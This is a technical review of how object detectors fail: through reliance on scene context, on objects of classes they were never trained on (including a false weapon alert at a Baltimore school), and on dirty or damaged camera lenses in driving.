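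The copies don't rule out learned co-occurrence, though. In one photograph the detector labelled a cow's foot "remote" when it was near a TV. In another it labelled the bottom of a partly covered plant "handbag" or "cup" near a person's hand. Each wrong label suits its surroundings. The paper shows these results only as pictures, without counts.

### Wild animals at new camera sites

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used unedited images to study unusual backgrounds. In their first example, a commercial tagging service gave the label "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow in a mountain pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore but no animal.

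Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when they sense heat or motion. They trained Faster R-CNN on images from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from other days at the same sites and from nine new sites in the same region. They also trained classifiers to name the animal, both on whole images and on crops around each animal.

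| Measure | Known sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Detection mAP, single images | 77.1–77.6 | 70.2–71.4 |
| Detection mAP, most confident detection in each sequence | 84.8–86.2 | 84.1–85.4 |
| Classification error, cropped animals | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Classification error, whole images | 19.1% | 41.0% |

Across two backbones, detection lost 6 or 7 points at new sites, while classification error more than doubled. The detector's task may have been easier, because Beery and colleagues describe a correct detection as one that overlaps the animal by at least 0.5 and don't mention the species. *ObjectCompose* (2024), a later study, also found that edited backgrounds affect detectors notably less than classifiers, and attributed this to how detectors are trained.

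Each camera takes a short burst of pictures, and keeping only the most confident detection from each burst nearly eliminated the difference in detection performance between familiar and new sites. New sites therefore mainly reduced performance on difficult frames, such as those with a small, blurred or badly lit animal. This method may not work in a car, where the detector can't always wait for a better frame.

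The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because a new site also changes the lighting, the camera angle and sometimes the camera model. Using all the training images from each site instead of half raised the crop classifier's accuracy at new sites only from 83.0% to 83.4%, so more images of the same places are unlikely to solve the problem. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed running a general animal detector first and then a classifier trained on a small set of local images.

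### When context helps

Context is most useful when the object provides little information. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) describes a well-known example in which a blurred shape looks like a car in a street scene. The same shape, turned 90 degrees and placed elsewhere in the scene, looks like a pedestrian. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) cites research in which context improved detection in noisy or low-quality images and under heavy occlusion.

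Zlotnikov and colleagues measured how much detectors rely on context to find small objects. They replaced the backgrounds of COCO photographs with artificial ones and checked whether five detectors still produced a well-placed box for each object, counting even boxes with very low scores. With a plain colour background, the share of objects with such a box fell by 2.8% overall and by 9.1% for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. With a blurry noise pattern, it fell by 8.4% overall and by 22.0% for small objects.

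Detectors rely on context much more for some classes than for others. Kayhan and van Gemert blacked out everything outside an object's box in COCO photographs and then gradually uncovered the surroundings. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 classified objects most accurately (90.2% and 87%) with 100 pixels of surroundings visible on each side. With no surroundings visible, Faster R-CNN lost 61% of its accuracy on bottles, and YOLOv3 lost more than 65% on baseball gloves, handbags and books. For cats, beds and giraffes, YOLOv3 was more accurate with no surroundings than with the full image.

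They also blacked out the object and left its surroundings visible. YOLOv3 was 4.7% more accurate with only the surroundings than with only the object. This comparison probably exaggerates the role of context, because a black rectangle still shows the object's size and shape. YOLOv3 even recognised TVs slightly better when they were blacked out, perhaps because a black rectangle looks like a switched-off screen.

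Context can't fix some errors. Barnea and Ben-Shahar calculated the most AP a detector could gain from knowing which other objects are in the image. This knowledge can help distinguish a real chair from a table or a patch of wall, but usually not a well-placed box on a chair from a badly placed one, since both have the same surroundings. Raising the scores of boxes in likely surroundings therefore raises those of badly placed boxes too, which may explain why adding context sometimes lowered AP.

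### Transformer detectors and more careful edits

The elephant experiment used detectors from before transformers became common, and its cut-out objects had unnaturally sharp edges. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves suggested that these edges might be out-of-distribution (OOD) and cause some of the errors. Later work has addressed both problems, but it has mostly measured detection of the out-of-place object rather than of the other objects in the image.

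*ContextShift*, by Zlotnikov and colleagues, is the closest study to a replication on transformer detectors. They tested Faster R-CNN, YOLO26M and three transformers (Deformable DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR) on COCO photographs. In one test, they moved an object to another place in the same photograph, without overlapping other labelled objects, and filled the hole it left. In another, they took 1,079 photographs of single objects and placed each object on 30 new natural backgrounds. The table shows the change in how often the detectors missed the edited object.

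| Edit | Faster R-CNN | YOLO26M | Deformable DETR | D-FINE | RF-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved within its photograph | +41% | 0% | +9% | +21% | +12% |
| New natural background | +227% | +159% | +90% | +152% | +184% |

The percentages are relative to the number of misses on the original images, so a detector that missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33 after a 227% increase. The transformers were less affected than Faster R-CNN, but a new background still roughly doubled or tripled their misses.

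Zlotnikov and colleagues counted misses among all labelled objects in the photographs with a moved object, and found 2–8% more than before the move. YOLO26M missed the moved objects no more often than before, but its total misses rose by 2.5%, so the extra misses must have been among the other objects. Moving an object therefore seems to have a small effect on the detection of objects elsewhere in the photograph, although the filled hole it left may have touched some of them.

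On new backgrounds, the detectors often failed to produce any usable box. Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5 and a score of at least 0.01. On the 20% of backgrounds that suited the object least, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%. Among objects that had one both before and after the background was changed, the average score fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the detector's threshold therefore recovers only some of the misses. False detections also fell, by 33–61%, partly because the researchers chose backgrounds without detectable objects.

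To check whether pasted edges caused the misses, they repeated the background test with five levels of blending, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing with matched brightness. Detectors still did worse on unsuitable backgrounds at every level, though the size of the effect varied. Another test used unedited COCO objects, sorted by how often their class appears in that kind of scene. The least typical fifth had 29–66% more misses than the middle fifth. The most typical fifth also had 8–23% more misses than the middle fifth, which a simple dependence on familiar surroundings doesn't explain. Objects in these groups may also differ in size or visibility, so context may not account for the whole difference.

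Some evidence suggests that realistic edits don't change the detections of other objects. *MObI* (2025) describes a generative model that redraws objects in driving scenes, and reports that a detector's boxes on untouched objects stayed almost identical. But the detector also used laser scans, and the model redrew each object in its original position, so nothing was out of place. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) describes a stricter check, which inserts an additional object that suits the scene and overlaps nothing, and counts any change in the other detections as an error.

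Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, avoided pasted edges by having an image generator draw whole scenes. They measured how typical a pair of classes is with normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))] / −log p(a, b),

where p(a) is the share of training images that contain class a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. The result is 0 if the two classes appear together as often as chance predicts and approaches −1 if they never do. For example, if toasters are in 1% of images, microwaves in 2% and both in 0.5%, they appear together 25 times as often as chance predicts, and their NPMI is 0.61.

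In real COCO photographs, the AP of Co-DINO, a transformer detector, was 9.5 points lower for objects that appeared with atypical objects than for those that appeared with typical ones. The gap was 5.4 points for a version with a larger backbone. In the generated scenes, the smaller version scored 90.8 for single objects on typical backgrounds and 87.9 on atypical ones. With four other objects in the scene, it scored 85.5 when those objects were typical and 77.3 when they were atypical. People named the main object 98.3% of the time in ordinary scenes and 97.3% of the time in scenes whose classes never appear together in COCO, so the generator probably wasn't drawing odd combinations badly.

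Training on images with pasted objects reduces the problem in generated scenes, but much less in real photographs. In generated scenes, Gairola and colleagues found an average gap of 6.3 points with standard training, 3.9 when they pasted random objects into the training images, and 1.0 when they pasted generated objects and favoured unusual pairs. In real photographs, the same methods reduced the gap only from 9.2 points to between 8.5 and 9.0. The methods that favoured unusual pairs also used a few training scenes from the generator that produced the test scenes, which may have improved their results on that test. Objects that appear alongside unusual objects may also be harder to detect in real photographs for other reasons, such as their size.

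## Objects of classes the detector was never taught

For years, it seemed reasonable to expect that a detector trained to find horses and cows but not elephants would not report an elephant, because everything outside its list of classes is background. Training examples contain far more background than objects. In a street photograph with three labelled objects, nearly all of Faster R-CNN's roughly 20,000 anchors are background. Standard tests also penalise false boxes, so a high average precision (AP) seemed to show that a detector had learned to ignore everything outside its classes.

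In 2020, Dhamija and colleagues tested how detectors respond to objects outside their training classes. They used detectors trained on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs. Those classes don't include elephants. In their opening example, Faster R-CNN labelled elephants "cow" with a score of 0.96 and "horse" with a score of 0.93, and RetinaNet gave the label "cow" a score of 0.77. Faster R-CNN's class scores for a single region add up to 1, so its two labels must come from different regions.

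### The open-set argument

Researchers call a test closed-set if it contains only classes from training, and open-set if it includes new ones. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, argued that a detector cannot learn to reject classes that are absent from its training images. It can learn to reject trees and fences because they appear in those images. Dhamija and colleagues similarly argued that because a detector must reject infinitely many classes and any dataset contains only a few of them, it is unrealistic to expect the detector to reject the rest.

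The argument shows that rejection isn't guaranteed, but a detector could still ignore a camel if the camel's features were closer to those of bushes and walls than to those of horses. Experiments are needed to measure how often detectors ignore objects of classes they were never taught.

Miller and colleagues tested SSD, a one-stage detector trained on COCO, on 30,000 computer-rendered images of rooms. Of the 182 kinds of object in the rooms, 100 belonged to no COCO class. At the setting with the best balance of precision and recall, SSD put 18,331 boxes with COCO labels on objects of these unknown kinds, about 0.6 per image. It found only 16.5% of the objects from classes it had been taught, so the rendered images were probably hard for it in other ways too.

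In one photograph taken by a robot on a university campus, SSD correctly detected a person but also reported a shelf of drinks as a refrigerator four times. Rejecting detections whose class scores were too evenly spread removed the correct detections of the person but left two of the refrigerators. In that photograph, at least, SSD's class scores were more concentrated for two detections of an unknown object than for its detections of a known one.

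Training a detector on more classes than its users need may reduce false detections. Dhamija and colleagues suggest that the additional categories in large datasets keep a detector from confusing those objects with the classes of interest. For example, a detector used to count cows might produce fewer false detections if it is also trained to recognize elephants. Training a model to reject examples that don't belong to any of its classes can serve the same purpose. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) describes a handwritten-digit classifier trained to reject letters and reports high accuracy at a low rate of false positives, although letters are only a sample of the inputs that aren't digits.

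### Known and unknown objects

Dhamija and colleagues sort objects by whether the detector should report them and whether training covered them. The table applies their categories to a street detector whose only classes are "car" and "pedestrian".

| Category | Meaning | Street example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | Trained class, similar to the training images | A parked car in daylight |
| Unknown known | Trained class, seen in a new way | A car on its roof, covered in snow |
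| Known unknown | Other object that training images contain as background | A litter bin |
| Unknown unknown | Other object that no training image contains | A bathtub that fell off a lorry |
| Mixed unknown | Other object in an image that also shows trained classes | A pushchair next to a labelled pedestrian |

Unknown knowns are known objects whose appearance has shifted, and the detector should report them. Dhamija and colleagues give examples that a detector misclassified in snow or rain, but they mention such cases mainly to set them aside. Unfamiliar scenery can also cause errors when no unknown object is present. In another of their photographs, a detector reported plain background as a train with a score of 0.86.

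The mixed category is needed because annotators of detection datasets draw boxes around the trained classes and leave everything else unmarked, so nobody has a record of which other objects the training images contain. The pushchair could be a known unknown or an unknown unknown, and finding out would mean searching all the training images. Han, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*, use the term for images that contain both known and unknown objects. They point out that this doesn't arise in image classification, where each image has one class, either known or unknown.

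Training lowers a detector's scores for unlabelled objects that are common in its training images. But Joseph, Khan and colleagues point out in *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) that even with this help, the detectors in the 2020 study mistook unknown objects for known classes.

### How each design represents background

The last layer of a detector computes one number per class, called a logit, for each candidate region. A formula then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1. Detectors differ in which formula they use and in whether background has its own logit.

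Some early detectors, such as OverFeat, had no background class. Their scores for the trained classes summed to 1, so they assigned one of those classes even to an empty stretch of road. Dhamija and colleagues report that this produced many false detections and that developers abandoned the approach.

Most two-stage detectors, including Faster R-CNN, add a background class and use the softmax formula. So does the one-stage SSD, and DETR's "no object" class has the same role. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials:

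score of class i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where the sum includes background.

RetinaNet has no background logit and scores each class separately with the sigmoid formula, 1/(1 + exp(−z_i)), so that a region containing several objects, such as a person on a chair with a cat in their lap, can score highly for all of them. If the region contains no trained class, every score should be low.

Suppose a camel is standing by the road and the region around it gets these invented logits:

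| Class | Logit | Softmax score | Sigmoid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 3 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Background | 2 | 0.24 | none |
| Cow | 1 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

With softmax, the background logit adds to the denominator and so lowers the horse score. If the background logit rose to 4, the horse score would fall to 0.26. The sigmoid scores would not change, because they don't use the background logit.

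Softmax has a different weakness because it depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 5 from all three logits, so that the evidence for each class is weak, leaves the horse score at 0.67. The sigmoid scores fall to 0.12 for horse and 0.02 for cow, low enough for most thresholds to discard them. So the example doesn't show that either formula is safer. Two networks trained with different formulas would also produce different logits for the camel.

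A softmax detector can report an object even when background has a higher score. Dhamija and colleagues explain that these detectors compare each class score with a threshold, not with the background score. If a box scores 0.26 for horse and 0.71 for background, a detector with a threshold of 0.2 still reports a horse. Requiring the class to outscore background would make the detector miss some known objects, because background can outscore the correct class on those too.

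Neither softmax nor sigmoid limits the score of an object that is very different from the training data. Dhamija and colleagues discuss this as open-space risk, the risk of assigning a trained class to inputs far from any training example. A linear last layer divides feature space with a boundary, and everything on one side counts as evidence for "horse", however far it is from any real horse. If every feature value of an object doubled, a last layer with no constant term would double all three logits. The horse score in the example would then rise to 0.87 with softmax and above 0.99 with sigmoid, although the object might be less like a horse than before.

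The YOLO family multiplies each class score by an objectness score, which is supposed to be high only if the region contains an object of a trained class. With an objectness of 0.1, even a class score of 0.9 gives a final score of only 0.09. But Dhamija and colleagues found high objectness scores on many unknown objects, and suggest that the score reflects whether a region contains any object at all. If a detector that was not trained on camels gave a camel an objectness of 0.9 and a class score of 0.8 for "horse", the result would be a false "horse" detection with a score of 0.72.

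### Adding images without any known object

The 2020 study proposed the first test protocol for open-set detection. As Han and colleagues describe it, detectors are trained on Pascal VOC and tested on VOC images combined with a varying number of COCO images that contain unknown objects. Of the 80 COCO classes, 20 match the VOC classes. The wilderness ratio is the ratio of images with unknown objects to images with known objects.

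The study also introduced a metric called Wilderness Impact, which compares precision with and without the errors on unknown objects:

WI = P_K / P_(K∪U) − 1,

where P_K is the precision when evaluators leave out detections on unknown objects, and P_(K∪U) is the precision when they include them. Suppose a detector reports 80 correct boxes and 20 other false ones, plus 20 boxes on unknown objects. Precision is 80/100 = 0.80 without the last group and 80/120 = 0.67 with it, so WI is 0.2. The formula simplifies to the number of detections on unknown objects divided by the number of all other detections, here 20/100. Precision depends on the threshold, so Joseph and colleagues calculate WI at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects.

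Han and colleagues report that the 2020 study found detectors with a background class, such as Faster R-CNN, handled unknown objects better than those with independent class scores, such as RetinaNet, or an objectness score, such as YOLOv2. It also found that closed-set tests overestimate the performance of most detectors.

Han and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer version of Faster R-CNN. They began with 5,000 VOC test images and added COCO images that contained no VOC class. The last column gives the number of unknown objects that the detector labelled as a trained class.

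| COCO images added | mAP on known classes | Wilderness Impact | Mislabelled unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | – | – |
| 2,500 | 78.0 | 0.09 | 6,015 |
| 5,000 | 74.5 | 0.16 | 12,409 |
| 20,000 | 63.9 | 0.33 | 48,618 |

The known objects are the same in every row, so the loss of 16 points of mAP comes entirely from false detections in the added images. A camera that mostly sees objects outside the trained classes would have a high wilderness ratio, so its precision would be lower than an mAP of 80 on the usual test suggests.

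Wilderness Impact (WI) may understate the damage. The number of added images grows eightfold from the second row to the last. At a fixed recall on the same known objects, detections on unknown objects should grow about as much, but WI grows less than fourfold. This is probably because the added images also produce false boxes that match no labelled object. The metric counts these among the "other" detections, which increases its denominator.

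The detector mislabelled about 2.4 objects per added image, counting detections with scores as low as 0.05. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the total for 20,000 images from 48,618 to 37,012 and barely changed mAP. A detector in a car would probably use a higher threshold and make fewer of these errors, but it would also miss more known objects. A threshold high enough to remove a false cow with a score of 0.96 would also remove most real cows.

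The ranking of the designs is less certain than the 2020 result suggests. Han and colleagues also compared Faster R-CNN with RetinaNet on images containing both VOC objects and objects of 20 other classes. RetinaNet mislabelled 38,071 unknown objects and Faster R-CNN 15,118, which fits the earlier ranking. But RetinaNet had a lower Wilderness Impact (WI), 0.15 against 0.18, and a similar mAP, 57.4 against 58.5. The count of mislabelled objects depends on how many low-scoring boxes a design produces, while WI compares detectors at the same recall. RetinaNet's WI could also be lower because it makes more false detections of other kinds.

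### When the detector reports nothing

*Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) points out that a standard Faster R-CNN cannot report an object as unknown, because its classifier has no such class. It can only give the object a wrong label or leave it out. Wilderness Impact (WI) penalises wrong labels but not omissions, so a detector that leaves out every unknown object gets a WI of 0, the best possible value.

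Reporting nothing for an unfamiliar object is correct when the task is counting cows, but it may be worse than mislabeling the object when a car is approaching a mattress in its lane. If the detector reports the mattress as a car, the test counts a false detection, but the vehicle can brake in response. If the detector reports nothing, it gives the path-planning software no sign of an obstacle. Radar or a laser scanner may still detect the mattress, so the danger is greatest in a vehicle that relies on its camera.

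Montoya and colleagues measured how often detectors produce no detections on a widely used benchmark for unknown objects. The benchmark uses images from COCO and Open Images to test detectors trained on VOC or on BDD100K, a large driving dataset. The table gives the percentage of images in which Faster R-CNN produced no detection above its threshold.

| Training data | Open Images | COCO |
|---|---|---|
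| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 27% | 36% |
| BDD100K (driving) | 59% | 45% |

The benchmark's usual metrics, AUROC and FPR95, exclude images without detections because they measure how well an additional score separates detections on familiar images from detections on unfamiliar ones. For the driving detector and Open Images, published results were based on only about 40% of the images.

Montoya and colleagues also found objects of trained classes in the benchmark's supposedly unfamiliar images. Some contained people, and others showed dining tables, a VOC class, with labels only for the spoons, knives, glasses and food on them. The benchmark counted correct detections of the people and tables as errors. These images are also more likely to get a detection than images without any trained class, so the tabulated percentages are probably too low for images that contain only unknown objects.

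They removed such images and sorted the rest by similarity to the trained classes. For the VOC detectors, "near" classes included zebras and foxes, which resemble VOC's horses and dogs, and laptops, which resemble televisions. The remaining classes were "far". For the driving detectors, all the unknown objects were "farther". The tests covered three detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and the transformer RT-DETR) and a range of scores for flagging detections as unknown.

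The detectors were most likely to give a trained label to near objects and least likely to give one to farther objects. But they also correctly flagged fewer of the farther objects as unknown, only about 3% with most kinds of score and 9% with the best kinds, compared with about 14% of near objects. They produced no box for most of the remaining farther objects. With image classifiers, by contrast, near classes are harder to recognise as unknown than far ones. A classifier gives every image some output that a score can flag, while a detector has to produce a box first.

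Han and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With 20 unknown classes (outdoor objects, accessories, appliances and trucks), Faster R-CNN mislabelled about 3.0 unknown objects per COCO image. When the test also included food, sports equipment, electronics and household objects, the average fell to 1.7. The images in the two tests may also have contained different numbers of objects, so similarity to the trained classes isn't the only possible explanation.

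COCO and Open Images mostly contain everyday photographs, so testing a detector on an elephant or a sofa in them shows little about how it would perform on a road. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of 1,500 real driving scenes chosen for unusual objects, with about four per scene and more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8% on it. A detector designed to find unknown objects also failed to find them reliably. Average recall normally combines several overlap requirements, some very strict, so the 12.8% figure also penalizes badly placed boxes and doesn't mean that the detectors reported nothing for the other 87% of objects.

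Asking a detector to report every unknown object would create a different problem, because it isn't clear what counts as an object. The wheels and mirrors of a parked car could each count, and so could hundreds of paving stones in a pavement. If annotators label only some of these, a test will count correct boxes on the others as errors. Montoya and colleagues consider this dependence on complete labels the main limitation of metrics for unknown objects. The task is better defined in driving, where the detector only needs to report things the car could hit.

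Some later detectors attach a score to each detection to flag unknown objects. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) presents one for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Such a score can't recover an object that the detector never reported. Other detectors accept class names as text, so a user can add "mattress" to the list, but only if they think of it in advance.

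### A bag of crisps near Baltimore

A false detection can also do harm when people act on it. In October 2025, a weapon detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student outside the school. The system, made by Omnilert, searches security camera images for guns. Armed police handcuffed and searched the student and found no weapon. He told reporters he had been holding an empty bag of crisps with both hands and one finger out.

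After the software sent the alert, human reviewers checked it and found no threat, according to BBC News. The principal missed their finding and contacted the school's safety team, who called the police. Either a more accurate detector or a cancellation that reached the principal would have prevented the incident.

The crisp bag looks like an unknown object that the detector assigned to a trained class, like the elephant that Faster R-CNN labelled a cow. This can't be confirmed because Omnilert's training data is not public. If the training images included many people holding crisp bags, the bag was a known unknown and the alert was an ordinary classification error, whereas if they included none, it was an unknown unknown. The position of the student's hands may also have mattered more than the bag. One published incident is not enough to determine the cause or to estimate how often the system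 raises false alerts, which would require the number of alerts and the hours of video the system processed.

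## Dirt, water and glare in front of the camera

Mud on the lens can also block part of a camera's view. Cameras on the outside of a car are the most exposed, since nothing shields them from road spray. For years researchers paid much more attention to bad weather than to dirty lenses. In cars driven by a person, software that detected a dirty lens only had to warn the driver that its other outputs were less reliable. In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) argued that a driverless car has to find the dirt and deal with it by itself. They found very little published work on how to do so.

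### How dirt and light change the image

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists the ways each part of a car's camera can fail. The table summarises the failures that involve dirt, water, damage or light.

| Cause | Effect on the image |
|---|---|
| Mud or dirt on the lens | Patches of various sizes that cover or dim the scene |
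| Dust on the image sensor | Small shadows, mostly round, that show up over light colours |
| Water drops | Small spots |
| Condensation | Haloes |
| Ice | Crystals over part of the view, or a sheet that blocks all of it |
| Scratched or broken lens | A line, or a more complicated pattern |
| Flare | Spots of various colours along a straight line, from light reflecting on the lenses |

Low sun can also overexpose part of the image, so that the pixels there lose all detail.

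According to *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020), the main difference between dirt and bad weather is that a cleaning system can remove dirt. Dirt also stays at the same pixels from frame to frame. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes images 1,280 pixels wide, a spot of mud 64 pixels wide near the centre blocks a strip of the scene about 0.6 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres. At 30 metres, the strip is 1.7 metres wide, which is enough to hide a pedestrian completely.

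Keeping the most confident detection from several frames helped at new camera-trap sites, but it helps less with mud, because the mud hides the same part of every frame. Most objects come out from behind the spot as the car drives on. However, if a car and a cyclist are both moving steadily towards the same point, the cyclist stays in nearly the same direction from the car, and so at nearly the same place in the image. If that place is behind the mud, the cyclist stays hidden until they are close enough to appear larger than the spot.

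Software can recognise dirt because it stays in the same place in the image while the car is moving and the scene slides past. This isn't a reliable sign by itself. Clouds and the sun are so far away that they also barely move in the image on a straight road, and raindrops do move in the image because they run down the glass.

### Finding dirt tile by tile

Uřičář and colleagues divided dirt into two classes by what a person can see behind it. In an opaque region, a person cannot tell what is behind the dirt. In a transparent region, the scene looks blurred or deformed, but its colours are still recognisable. Water can count as opaque because the classes are based on how the dirt affects the image rather than what it is made of.

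They took 76,448 frames, every tenth one from short recordings, and annotators outlined the dirty regions by hand. About half of the frames were clean. The team planned to release 5,000 of the frames as part of WoodScape, a 2019 driving dataset recorded with fisheye cameras on all sides of a car. Their network labels either a whole image or each tile of 64 by 64 pixels. On tiles, it found about 99% or more of the dirt on each of the four cameras, but 29–41% of its flags were wrong. A network trained only on the front and rear cameras did worse on the side cameras, which have a very different perspective.

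A year later, Das and colleagues changed the network to predict coverage, which is the share of a tile's pixels that belong to each class. Earlier versions gave each tile the class with the highest score. In their example, a tile scores 47% for clean, 35% for opaque, 13% for semi-transparent and 5% for transparent. The software treats the tile as clean and doesn't trigger a wash, although the three kinds of dirt together score 53%. The new network's typical error (root mean square) was about 0.1 for each class, so it might output 30% or 50% for a tile that is 40% opaque. It needs only rough outlines for training, and its soiling part runs about ten times as fast as one that labels every pixel.

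Das and colleagues also tested ordinary classification, with each image divided into 4 by 4 tiles. The network correctly classified 91% of clean tiles and 89% of opaque tiles, but only 70% of semi-transparent and 58% of transparent ones. Human annotators also disagreed about where transparent ends and semi-transparent begins. Based on totals calculated from the published counts, the network classified 0.8% of the dirty tiles as clean and 9% of the clean tiles as dirty. It often misclassified clouds and sun glare as opaque dirt.

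A third of the tiles in that test were dirty, far more than on a typical drive. If only 1 tile in 100 were dirty and the error rates stayed the same, the network would correctly flag about 1 of every 100 tiles and wrongly flag about 9. Software could reduce these false alarms by waiting to see whether a flag persists while the car turns.

The error rates could also be higher on new recordings. Neither paper describes keeping all the frames of one recording together when splitting the images into training and test sets. Two frames half a second apart can show the same mud in the same place, so a network can do well on the second by memorising the first. Das and colleagues found that flipping the training images, changing their colours and adding noise made the results worse, although such changes usually help. They suspected that the images had too little variety, which rewarded memorising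 them.

Both networks can share their first layers with an object detector, which saves computing power in the car. Das and colleagues trained the detector first, then froze the shared layers and trained the soiling part. They did this partly because their images of real soiling have no labels for cars or people. Without those labels, the images can't be used to measure how many cars or people a detector misses when the lens is dirty.

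### Washing the lens, lowering confidence and restoring the image

The most direct response is to wash the lens. The system Uřičář and colleagues describe sprays warm water to clear ice, and some systems then blow off the remaining drops with air. Each false alarm uses water from a tank that somebody has to refill, so precision matters as well as recall.

Until the lens is clean, the car can switch off the functions that depend on the camera or give their outputs less weight. Uřičář and colleagues consider it simple but impractical to switch everything off at any sign of dirt, because much of the image may still be usable. They suggest lowering the confidence of the outputs as the dirt gets worse, and locating the dirt so that functions can continue in the clean regions.

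Lowering confidence scores can cause missed detections. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian behind a transparent smear with a score of 0.6, and the software halves all scores in that tile. The pedestrian's score drops to 0.3, below a threshold of 0.5, so the software discards a correct detection. Marking the tile as poorly visible instead, so that the planning software slows the car down, avoids this problem.

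Dirt on part of the lens may also affect detections in the clean regions. Many older vision algorithms compute each result from a small neighbourhood, so a car can disable them where the lens is dirty and keep using them elsewhere. Neural networks combine information from much larger areas, and Uřičář and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had studied how they behave when part of the image is dirty. Objects pasted into an image can change detections elsewhere in it, which suggests that dirt could too, although mud looks very different from those objects.

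Another option is to restore the image before the detector processes it. Uřičář and colleagues did this while looking for a way to produce more training images. They used CycleGAN, which needs a set of clean images and a set of dirty ones but no matching pairs, to train one network to add dirt and another to remove it. The first network produced dirt after several tens of passes through the training images. They judged that the second did quite a good job, but only towards the end of the 200 passes. Adding generated images to the training set of the soiling-detection network raised the share of dirty images it found from 55% to 58%, while its false alarm rate stayed at 14%.

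Removing dirt is harder because the network has to fill the gap with something that fits the rest of the picture. If the dirt is transparent, the network can use the blurred colours that show through. If the dirt is opaque, the network has no information about what is behind it. If most training images show empty road in that place, the network will probably fill in empty road, even if a child is standing there. The image would look clean, and the detector would miss the child. Uřičář and colleagues judged the restored images by eye and did not run a detector on them, so their results don't show whether restoration improves detection.

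A direct test of restoration needs a dirty and a clean image of the same scene. One research group dripped water on one lens and kept the lens next to it dry. Uřičář and colleagues objected that slow dripping doesn't reproduce real rain, which splashes hard against the lens.

### Simulated camera failures and six detectors

Ceccarelli and Secci measured how much various camera failures reduce detection. They altered images from KITTI, the German street dataset, in 130 ways, and each alteration gave a complete new set of test images. For dirt, scratches, rain, ice and condensation, they laid pictures of the real thing over each image, including 36 of dirt, 16 of scratched lenses and 5 of rain. They computed other failures directly, such as 25 levels of blur and 10 levels of brightness.

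Four of the six detectors use a single camera. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, compare the images from a pair of cameras and also output three-dimensional boxes. For these two, Ceccarelli and Secci altered the images from only one camera. The table gives average precision (AP) for cars in percent, with a required overlap of 0.7. The first number in each cell is the average over all the pictures of that failure, and the number in brackets is for the worst picture.

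| Detector | Clean images | Dirt | Broken lens | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastBox | 87 | 86 (78) | 83 (68) | 71 (38) |
| SqueezeDet | 86 | 84 (74) | 83 (69) | 67 (33) |
| SqueezeDet+ | 89 | 88 (78) | 87 (72) | 74 (41) |
| ResNet50 | 88 | 86 (78) | 82 (60) | 67 (21) |
| DSGN, flat boxes | 90 | 90 (88) | 89 (87) | 87 (81) |
| DSGN, 3D boxes | 71 | 69 (66) | 69 (64) | 62 (50) |
| Disp R-CNN, flat boxes | 90 | 90 (89) | 89 (81) | 84 (71) |
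| Disp R-CNN, 3D boxes | 58 | 57 (53) | 56 (48) | 48 (27) |

On average, dirt lowered the single-camera detectors' scores by 1 to 2 points, scratches by 2 to 6 and rain by 15 to 21. These averages depend on which pictures the researchers used, so they don't prove that rain is worse than dirt. ResNet50 scored 87 with the mildest picture of rain, almost as high as on clean images, but only 21 with the worst. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute such differences partly to the size and number of the drops. Position probably matters too, because a stain may hide many cars if it covers the lane ahead but none if it covers the sky.

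Dark stripes across the image and black pixels from a faulty sensor reduced AP by at most about 4 points, even with 500 black pixels. Flare lowered FastBox's AP from 87 to 60 and SqueezeDet+'s from 89 to 57. In the worst cases, ice and condensation severely affected all six detectors. Averaging each pixel over a block of 10 by 10 pixels left no detector with an AP above 60, although a person could still make out the vehicles.

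How bad an image looks to a person does not reliably predict how a detector will perform on it. A lens bends each colour slightly differently, and cameras normally correct for this. When Ceccarelli and Secci simulated a mild failure of this correction, which leaves coloured fringes around objects, FastBox's AP fell from 87 to 23. None of the six detectors was clearly more robust than the others across all the failures.

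The study is limited as evidence about dirty lenses. Laying a picture of dirt over an image reproduces the dirt's shape, but not necessarily the way real mud or water scatters light from the scene. AP also combines misses and false detections across the whole image, so the table doesn't show whether drops or stains ever produced false detections, or whether cars behind a stain were harder to detect than cars elsewhere.

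Ceccarelli and Secci also tested a driving program that planned a path from the images of one front camera. They ran it in a simulator, where errors can add up over many frames. In 150 runs with clean images, the car had 4 collisions. With camera failures, most collisions happened in turns, and the car usually still avoided a vehicle directly ahead. The five worst failures were blur, noise, condensation, a black image and a broken lens. The detectors had tolerated most broken lenses, but the simulator test used only one picture of a broken lens, much smaller images and a program that outputs a path instead of boxes, any of which could explain the difference.

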